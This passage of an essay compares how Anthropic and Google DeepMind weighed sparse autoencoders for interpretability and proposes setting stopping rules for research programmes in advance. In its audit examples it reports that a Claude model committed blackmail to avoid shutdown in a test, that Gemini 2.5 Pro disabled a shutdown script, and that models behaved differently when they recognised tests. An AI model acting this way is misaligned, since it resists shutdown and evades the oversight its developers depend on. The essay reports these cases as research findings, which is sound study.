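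The researchers had chosen latents that were hard to tell apart, so the score near 0.5 doesn't mean that descriptions of latents are usually worthless. Ten groups is also a very small sample. Still, auditors often need to tell similar latents apart. In a test scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, several latents seemed to be about desperation. Turning up one of them made the model commit blackmail, and turning up the others had no effect. The connections had pointed to the right one, because only that latent was connected to later latents for acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

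### From latents to words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced a method for describing activations in words, says that SAEs and attribution graphs taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". In the full paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also criticise SAEs for having unpredictable gaps.

Anthropic's researchers used the new method, without needing an SAE, to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian during its audit. The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was strongly representing the user's first language as Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language.

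In another case, researchers used both methods. They rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and had gone back to that answer. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. They then drew an attribution graph, which showed that a latent for "ends with 91" had been active while the model read the sum and had outweighed one for "ends with 92" that came from the tool's result.

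The descriptions need checks like this because they often contain false details. A description of a text on Korean history might include a historical source that isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust the general themes more than the details. As long as the newer method produces such errors, Anthropic has a reason to keep an independent method, though it can also check a description against the training data or by steering the model.

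In July 2026 Anthropic added a third approach, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how the lens picks out a small, changing set of words that the model hasn't said but that name the concepts it is reasoning with.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Both laboratories drew on the autumn 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that audit, SAEs were no better at making the model less aware of being tested than a simple steering direction taken from two contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind's researchers opened their argument for simple methods with this example.

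SAEs did play a part in the audit. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives more than twenty pages to the model's internals, including how they changed during training. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, on the Alignment Forum, that latents related to evaluations became more active late in training, and that Anthropic steered the model with some of these latents and with contrasting prompts. When the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it mentioned tests much less and in some cases behaved worse. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

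The SAEs helped show what training had done, and the simple direction was enough to change the model's behaviour. But the audit isn't strong evidence that SAEs are good for exploring, because the researchers knew what to look for before they used one.

DeepMind's team also says that the steering direction might contain some misaligned concepts as well as awareness of being tested. Subtracting it could then have caused part of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't think this happened, but a laboratory that uses such a direction should check for it.

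### Different goals

A commenter on *LessWrong* suggested early on that DeepMind was judging SAEs by their immediate usefulness, while Anthropic saw them as a step towards ambitious interpretability. This was an outsider's inference, and the commenter called it a straw man of both sides. The DeepMind team's own statements support the claim about DeepMind well. The team chose practical tasks to decide whether SAEs were worth more work, and by December 2025 it had openly given up on complete reverse-engineering.

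Anthropic's reasons for continuing are harder to confirm. Amodei's goal of detecting most problems by 2027 is ambitious, but it doesn't require a complete list of a model's concepts, and several incomplete methods might achieve it together. By 2026 Anthropic was using its tools mainly to answer particular questions in audits, such as why a model had switched to Russian, which DeepMind's team would count as pragmatic work.

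The two laboratories' goals also differed less in March 2025 than they did later. Smith and colleagues still called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem, but they doubted that SAEs would solve it. The difference in goals therefore helps to explain why DeepMind's team felt free to change direction, but not why the two laboratories read the evidence on SAEs differently.

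### Different tests of success

The two teams judge methods differently, and this explains more of why their decisions differed. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wanted SAEs to beat a well-built baseline, or at least to come close while doing something fundamentally different. Anthropic's researchers more often ask whether a tool leads them to a hypothesis that they can then confirm another way, as they did with the sum and the rigged tool.

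Suppose an SAE leads an auditor to the cause of some odd behaviour in three hours, and a text search would have found it in two. The SAE fails by DeepMind's standard. An auditor who only asks whether the SAE led to the truth will count it as a success, and may never learn that the search would have been faster. A laboratory that follows Anthropic's approach can therefore use an expensive tool for years without learning that a cheap one would do. DeepMind's approach is weak in a different way, because it requires someone to think of the task in advance, and SAEs are supposed to be most useful when nobody has done so.

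Both laboratories have described how they judge their work. It is an inference that their different standards led them to spend differently on SAEs, but it explains what happened well. The same audit could make DeepMind less interested in SAEs, because SAEs hadn't beaten a simpler method, and give Anthropic no reason to stop, because SAEs had contributed to a successful investigation.

Some of Anthropic's results would also satisfy Google DeepMind's researchers, who want evidence that doesn't rely on terms from interpretability. They would give little weight to a report that a latent "represents desperation", but more to a demonstration that turning up the latent makes a model commit blackmail. The test on Haiku 4.5 demonstrated this, but it didn't compare the latent with a simple steering direction for desperation, a comparison DeepMind would also have wanted.

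### Access, and tools already paid for

Google DeepMind's researchers say Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic succeeded partly because it had early access to new models and to private records of their training.

But DeepMind's team has this kind of access too. It searched the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro and found some signs that the model suspected it was being tested, along with odd expressions of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". Access gives both teams an advantage over academics, but it can't by itself explain why Anthropic continued while DeepMind cut back.

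The two companies may differ more in which tools are ready to run on their best models. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. They considered methods that use the model's internals, but these needed a lot of resources to apply to such a large model. They read its written reasoning instead and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. Once they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied, and they ended the project. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, could draw an attribution graph when they wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 had lied about the rigged tool.

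Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that training an SAE for a new model takes the equivalent of 100 hours of researchers' time, and that each investigation takes 5 hours less with the SAE than with the next best method. A laboratory that already has the software to train and display SAEs for its largest models recovers that time after 20 investigations. A laboratory that must first spend the equivalent of 1,000 hours on the software needs 220. The first could be right to continue and the second right to stop, even if they agreed exactly on how useful SAEs are.

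DeepMind's team advises researchers to try simple methods first, but adds that what counts as simple depends on what they already have, and that anyone who can easily generate attribution graphs should use them as a standard tool. This reasoning may explain why Anthropic continued, but that is an inference, since the company hasn't published what its SAEs cost or how much time they save.

Under this argument, past spending on SAEs doesn't justify spending more, and DeepMind had spent a lot on them before it cut back. Only the savings on future investigations count. If SAEs save no time on a task, as with detecting harmful requests, using them more often won't recover the money spent on them. Being easy to reuse is a reason to keep SAEs, but it supports basic research on them only if that research makes the next SAE less expensive or more useful. Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons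 can do as well as SAEs for tracing circuits weakens the case even for reuse, because neurons are already part of the model.

### Commitment from the top

Amodei's essay may have protected SAE research at Anthropic. When a chief executive sets a public target for interpretability, a team leader can more easily ask for people and computing power, and would find it more awkward to announce cutbacks. This is an inference with little evidence to support it. The essay appeared after the circuit-tracing work, so it can't have caused that work, although Amodei presumably held similar views earlier.

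Amodei's essay is also consistent with either keeping or dropping SAEs, because it commits Anthropic to interpretability in general. That commitment is a reason to keep working on SAEs only as long as the people in charge think they are the best method. Anthropic's newer methods serve the 2027 target just as well, and the company could drop SAEs without breaking any promise Amodei made.

The DeepMind team may have faced pressure in the opposite direction, from a company that wanted useful products. In December 2025 the team denied this, writing that it had a lot of autonomy and simply thought its new approach was best, though a team under pressure might write the same thing. But its members also had a safety reason for working on products. Shah and Farquhar explain that today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research that progress on current models will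 carry over. They used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities, and changed their minds as they came to think that dangerous systems might be near.

### Exploring first or choosing the task first

While DeepMind's researchers were writing their December statement, Lindsey contrasted their way of working with his own. His team starts with an interesting question and tries whatever comes to mind, including latents, probes and steering. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that real people were using it. The steered model blackmailed more often. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't change how often it blackmailed anyone, so the researchers had to keep exploring to understand the results.

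DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. It recommends that researchers who want to continue without a proxy task set another time limit, and extend only once. Two two-week limits might have ended Lindsey's longer exploration of the "Assistant" character before it succeeded, although the team also allows people to continue if they see signs of progress.

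How useful a team finds SAEs depends partly on how it works, though neither laboratory spells this out. A team that explores first often doesn't yet know what to look for, which is when SAEs seem to be most useful. If a team chooses its task first, it usually knows the concept already and can train a probe on examples of it. The exploratory team therefore gets more out of the same SAE, and each team's experience will tend to confirm its opinion of the method.

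This can't be the main explanation for Anthropic's investment. Lindsey's team had only five people when DeepMind's researchers described it, and others at Anthropic worked on SAEs too. His team also ended up with a simple steering direction for Sonnet 4.5, so exploring first doesn't commit anyone to using SAEs.

Anthropic and DeepMind judged success by different tests, which best explains why Anthropic continued its work on SAEs in March 2025 while DeepMind cut back. The best explanation for why Anthropic kept using SAEs in its audits afterwards is that tools it already had took less effort to use. Under either explanation, both laboratories could have read the evidence correctly.

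### How far apart they were by late 2026

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Research on better SAEs | A low priority since March 2025 | Small improvements in 2025 and 2026 |
| SAEs for recent models | Released for Gemma 3, for outsiders to use | Trained for new models and used in audits |
| Working with a concept someone has named | Linear probes in Gemini | Steering, with and without latents |
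| Describing activations in words | Research that builds on Anthropic's J-lens | Natural language autoencoders and the J-lens |

The last row shows how much the two had in common by then. People who had disagreed about SAEs were now improving the same alternative, methods that turn activations into words. In 2026 Nanda co-wrote posts on a variant of the J-lens that works better on a model's early layers, and on a benchmark of 3,356 questions that tests how well such tools read a model's intermediate thoughts. Shah and Farquhar say that their interpretability team is preparing for models that no longer reason in readable text, and these methods would be useful for that.

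The remaining disagreement is mainly over whether SAEs belong among the standard tools for auditing a new model, and whether basic research on them deserves regular effort. The laboratories' research updates don't give figures for SAEs, so it is hard to say how much money or how many people this involves.

Readers can also easily mistake a small project for a change in company policy. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and presents a new kind. An ordinary SAE can produce thousands or millions of active latents for one conversation, many of them about grammar or particular words. Kevin Der and two co-authors averaged the activations over a whole message and trained an SAE on the averages. When a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, the ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about numbers, while the new SAE's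 strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the new latents described a message more fully 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking the right message out of ten, at 74% against 95%. The test compared two SAEs, so the results don't show that either is better than asking a language model to summarise the message.

This project doesn't show that Anthropic was recommitting itself to SAEs, because it came from the company's fellowship programme, in which Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Fellows work with Anthropic's researchers on questions the company cares about, so their projects show what it finds interesting, but not where it has decided to put its own staff. In November, five months after this project, Shone and Dunlap, who were in the same programme, published their case for reading neurons directly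 instead of using SAEs, so the two projects can't both represent company policy. Nanda's posts call for the same caution as evidence of DeepMind's policy, because he supervises many researchers who don't work there.

Audits of new models are better evidence of Anthropic's policy, because the company has to choose its tools under time pressure and relies on the results. In the audit of Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it was still training SAEs and using them alongside its newer methods. Auditing its best models without SAEs would be a much clearer sign of a change of course than anything a fellow publishes.

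## Setting the terms of patience in advance

When DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research, it didn't say how much progress would bring it back, or by when. A laboratory can avoid this kind of vagueness by settling its terms before the results come in:

1. Write down exactly what claim the laboratory is paying to test. "SAEs can find problems that nobody has named" could turn out to be false. "SAEs are promising" is too vague to fail.
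2. Ask a supporter and a sceptic to agree on the tests and on what each result would mean.
3. Fix the review date, the baselines and the margin by which the method has to beat them.
4. Keep the terms and all the results, good and bad, where people outside the team can read them.
5. Decide how many people will move to other work after each failure, and what result would bring them back.
6. If the method might still recover, keep a small group on it, but not one too small to make progress.

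Researchers and companies have tried most of these steps elsewhere, with mixed results.

### Tests that both sides accept

DeepMind's team did some of this in its probing experiment. Smith and colleagues looked for a task that had an objective measure, that other people cared about, and at which SAEs might have an edge. They expected even a failure to be useful, because the task could then serve as a test for future SAEs. But after the results were out, Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might have lost. If the team had asked him beforehand, they could have changed the test or agreed that a failure would count for little.

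*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a large adversarial collaboration, which is a study that rivals design together. Supporters of the two theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed in advance what each theory predicted, what would count as a pass and how they would interpret a failure. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people who were looking at images. They found little sign of the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted in the front of the brain when an image disappeared, or of the sustained synchrony that integrated information theory predicted among areas at the back.

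Neither side had to give up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues point out that theorists can change their minds about which part of the brain matters and keep the mathematical core of their theory, much as Lakatos would have expected. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) reports that the researchers declined to give a verdict and that supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. This is disappointing for anyone who wants to know which theory is true. A funder doesn't need to know that, because it can agree in advance to move its money after a failure without anyone having to declare the theory dead.

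The researchers also decided beforehand how much each prediction mattered. For example, they marked one prediction about the front of the brain as non-critical for integrated information theory. An SAE team could do the same. Detecting harmful requests would be critical for the claim that SAEs make good detectors but minor for the claim that they find problems nobody has named.

The tests that everyone accepts may not be the ones that matter. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration, Intrepid, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises on peripheral matters. Supporters and critics of SAEs might agree most easily on a small test that neither minds losing. To guard against this, each side could say in advance how many people it would reassign if the test failed, and if both say "none", they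 need a different test.

Some disagreements about SAEs are hard to settle by experiment, such as whether a complete list of concepts is a sensible goal. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) proposes a five-step template for such disputes, based on its authors' own collaboration in the philosophy of physics. The collaborators publish a result only after meeting a condition for progress that both sides agreed on. A laboratory shouldn't copy that rule, because it also needs to know when two people have tried for months to agree and failed.

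### Two weeks for an idea, longer for a programme

Google DeepMind's researchers give a new direction about two weeks, with one extension if they need it. They stop every few days to ask whether they have found anything, and at the end they ideally talk to someone outside the project. If an approach fails, they may try another on the same problem for two more weeks, so the limit applies to each approach rather than to the problem or the whole programme. They allow more time for work with slow experiments, such as designing new architectures.

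About eighteen consecutive four-week attempts would fit in the seventeen months between Bricken and colleagues' paper and DeepMind's announcement. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of working if the programme is sound. A single failure is then likely, and applying the two-week rule to whole programmes would stop nearly all of them. But a sound programme would fail eighteen times in a row only about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸), provided the attempts were really different, and someone who judges each attempt separately may never notice such a run.

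A programme's review should therefore come after several attempts and at least one of the agreed tests. Six months seems reasonable for SAEs, since it leaves time for about six attempts. A review six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper would have shown that DeepMind's team was improving its scores but had not found out whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

The best-known evidence for giving basic research longer than six months comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which compared two groups of similarly accomplished life scientists. Scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health faced short review cycles, had to promise specific results and often lost their funding if they failed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded the others for five years at a time, often renewed their funding and urged them to take risks, according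 to MIT News. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and more often explored new lines of research.

The blog Nintil suggests that the effect is too large to be true and notes that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports a narrow elite. The two funders also differ in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the longer funding period. For SAEs, it matters more that Howard Hughes funds people rather than projects, so its scientists can drop a method that isn't working and try another without losing their support. A laboratory could copy this by promising its SAE researchers five years of employment while reviewing the work on SAEs every six months.

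Some evidence also suggests that funders can review research more often without being hostile to risk. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) studies ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy research and lets its staff end, cut or extend projects already under way. Staff often made such changes, especially to timelines, and responded more to bad performance than to good. Goldstein and Kearney think this flexibility can make public research funding more productive if the agency is willing to take large risks at the start.

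### Who should set the rule

A team may be a poor judge of when to stop its own project. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), researchers gave senior executives a failing product launch and found that they strongly tended to continue it. The researchers then tried five ways of reducing this tendency. Giving the executives better information helped little, as did having them commit at launch to stopping rules they had written themselves. Decisions improved when the executives had committed to a rule chosen for them or when a new person decided, but some of the bias remained.

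This is a problem for a team that hopes to hold itself to a deadline by writing it down. Somebody else should set the rule, perhaps the head of another team, but the SAE researchers should help choose the tests because they know the method best.

Drug companies behave in a similar way with real money. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, examined more than 10,000 clinical trial projects. Companies stopped about 31% of projects between phases, but a delay one standard deviation longer in one phase made them about 4 percentage points less likely to stop before the next. The effect was about as large when the delay came from crowded trial sites, which has nothing to do with the drug's quality, so it probably wasn't caused by companies learning something good about their drugs. It was also twice as large when the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the phase.

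The extra commitment left companies with less room for new projects, but it also made them more likely to bring to market some drugs for diseases that had no other treatment.

Replacing the person who decides has a drawback too, since a newcomer knows less about the research. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) tested an alternative in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* They presented the first decision as a real option, meaning that early spending secures the right to decide later whether to continue. People who had made that first decision took bad news more seriously and were less likely to persist than newcomers. A laboratory head could announce a first year of SAE work as a way to find out whether SAEs are useful, rather than as a commitment to them. The experiments concerned business decisions, so they are only moderate evidence about laboratories. DeepMind's team, however,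 did cut back a programme that its own members had built.

Splitting the money into stages isn't enough by itself to stop a weak programme. *Stage-Gate Escalation*, an article on the former phone maker Sony Ericsson, describes how weak projects got through a process that was supposed to stop them. Early on, managers knew too little to show that a project's business case was wrong. Later they could have found out, but by then they were concentrating on finishing. When they lowered their estimates, the project attracted attention from senior people, which seems to have made stopping less likely. The same could happen in SAE research. In 2023 it was too early for a fair test, and by the time one was possible, a laboratory might have been busy training SAEs for its next model.

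### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory has ten people working on SAEs. All the numbers here are invented. The head thinks there is a 20% chance that the programme is sound, meaning that it will eventually succeed. A supporter and a sceptic have agreed on three tests, one every six months. They expect a sound programme to pass each test 70% of the time and an unsound one to pass 20% of the time. If p is the chance that the programme is sound before a test, a failure changes it to:

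p′ = 0.3p / (0.3p + 0.8(1 − p))

With p at 20%, this is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.64), or about 8.6%.

The head also has to decide how much success would be worth compared with what each person would achieve on other work. For most of the staff, she thinks a successful SAE programme would be worth 20 times as much, so they should stay as long as the chance of success is above 5%. The first two people on a programme add more than the ninth and tenth, so for them she puts the value of success at 40 times as much and the threshold at 2.5%.

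| Failures so far | Chance that the programme is sound | What the head has promised to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Keep all ten people |
| 1 | 8.6% | Keep all ten people |
| 2 | 3.4% | Keep two and move eight |
| 3 | 1.3% | End the programme |

The first failure more than halves the chance of success, but nobody is reassigned. An observer might think the head is ignoring the result, which is a good reason to publish the table before the first test.

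The same arithmetic can be used to decide when to restore staff or restart the programme. If SAEs passed a test after two failures, the chance would rise from 3.4% to about 11%, and the eight people should return. If the programme had ended after three failures and another laboratory's SAEs then passed an equally good test, the chance would rise from 1.3% to about 4.4%, which is enough to restart with two people but not with ten.

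Suppose the second test has the same flaw as the first. For instance, both might ask SAEs to detect a concept that somebody named in advance, as the early tests of real SAEs did. Any programme that failed the first test will then fail the second, whether or not it is sound, so the head learns nothing from the second failure. The chance stays at 8.6% and all ten people should stay. If the programme also failed a third test without the flaw, the chance would fall to 3.4%. The team would shrink then, the point at which the original table ended it. A head who only counted failures would have moved eight people one test too early.

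Most pairs of tests overlap only partly. If there is a 50% chance that the second test repeats the first, a second failure lowers the figure to about 6.3%, which is still above the threshold for the whole team. The supporter and the sceptic should therefore say in advance which tests they will count as a single test.

Some researchers already work this way. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, another paper from Intrepid, specifies which theory its experiment will be most informative about. The researchers publicly register every theory's predictions and set out in advance the Bayesian method they will use to compare the theories, so that nobody can later choose whichever way of combining the results suits them.

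### Signs of too much patience

A struggling programme can keep changing its claim about what its method is good for. For example, a team that promised SAEs would make good detectors might ask for a renewal because they are good for discovery. The new claim may well be true, and it isn't an excuse in this case, since discovery was an old hope for SAEs. But the team should record that the old claim failed and apply again for the new one, with a new estimate and new tests. Comparing the first application with the latest one is the easiest way to notice the change.

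Sunk costs show up in the reasons people give for continuing a programme. If the team justifies renewal by pointing to three years of work, or to how much has gone wrong and how close it must now be, the head should ask whether she would start the programme today.

A bad test is harder to notice because its results look like evidence. One sign of a bad test is that the supporter and the sceptic expect nearly the same result whether or not the programme is sound. Suppose a sound programme would pass 50% of the time and an unsound one 40%. If the head starts out 20% confident that the programme is sound, it would take nine independent failures to bring that below 5%, or four and a half years at one test every six months. DeepMind's researchers suggest asking whether a success would change your mind about the larger goal, and the same question is worth asking about a failure.

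Researchers can also check some tests before using them. Chanin made artificial activations from known directions and built an SAE that was perfect by construction, to see how it scored on the usual kinds of test. If a perfect SAE would fail a test, as Marks suspected was the case with DeepMind's, a real SAE's failure on that test is only weak evidence against the SAE.

The most comfortable mistake is to improve a score that nobody uses, because the team can report progress at every review even though no auditor has asked for the latest SAE in preference to the last one. Some of that progress may not be real. Chanin ran standard tests five times on the same SAE to see how much the scores varied by chance. Two single scores had to differ by about 0.008 on the most reliable test before the difference meant anything, and by 0.083 on one of the least reliable, where the average score was only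 0.094. The margin in step 3 has to be larger than this noise, and the head should ask at each review what someone did with the new SAE that they couldn't do before.

Wealthy laboratories may be especially prone to these mistakes. *Firm-level effects of staged investments in innovation* (2020), a study of 2,790 German firms, argues that plentiful resources make managers too optimistic and slow to move money out of weak projects. The firms' records don't show this directly. Among firms that invested in stages, the richer ones both started and abandoned more projects, but that may also be because they could afford to try more things.

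### Signs of too little patience

A laboratory is probably too strict if it stops after one failure, or before anyone has tried a known repair. If DeepMind's team had stopped before fine-tuning its SAEs on conversations, it would have blamed the method for what was partly a fault in the training data.

Strict rules also affect what people choose to work on. *Motivating Innovation* (Klingebiel, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who doubted their ability at a task, and so ran a high risk of having their project stopped, often avoided innovating at all. A head may never notice this effect, because nobody proposes the projects they avoid. If she oversees many programmes, though, she can check how many pass their first test. In the invented example, about 30% should pass, counting the sound and the unsound together. If 90% pass, people are probably proposing only safe work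 or choosing easy tests. Promising researchers a job after their project ends should help, because a method could then fail without its researchers losing their jobs.

Small teams also need fair treatment. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects whose budget or timeline ARPA-E had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than uncut projects of about the same final size. This may be partly because the agency cut the weaker projects. But a team that has lost eight of its ten people also has to abandon half-finished work and plan again. The remaining two should get work that two people can do, such as rerunning the agreed tests on each new model, and the head shouldn't count six months without results as another failure.

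### Does this answer Feyerabend?

Feyerabend asked why, if waiting is allowed, one shouldn't wait a little longer. In the example, the head can answer after the third failure that, with a 1.3% chance of a success worth 40, even the first two people would achieve about half as much on SAEs as on other work. She can admit that her rule would mistakenly end a sound programme 2.7% of the time, because that is how often one would fail all three tests.

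But Feyerabend could reply that she chose the numbers. If she had started by giving SAEs a 10% chance, her rule would have ended the programme after two failures. With a starting chance of 50%, it would have taken four. Nothing known about SAEs in 2023 could have shown which figure was right, and the values of 20 and 40 are no easier to defend. The procedure therefore doesn't give Lakatos the time limit that Feyerabend said he lacked, because the limit still depends partly on somebody's opinion.

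Setting the terms in advance gives people's initial opinions less influence and makes those opinions easier to challenge. People who start as far apart as 10% and 50% will disagree for only two more tests, as long as they have agreed on what the tests mean. An SAE researcher can argue more easily with a starting figure of 20% than with a team head who says, after a disappointing year, that the team has had long enough. Both sides also have to settle any arbitrary choices before they know whom those choices will favour.
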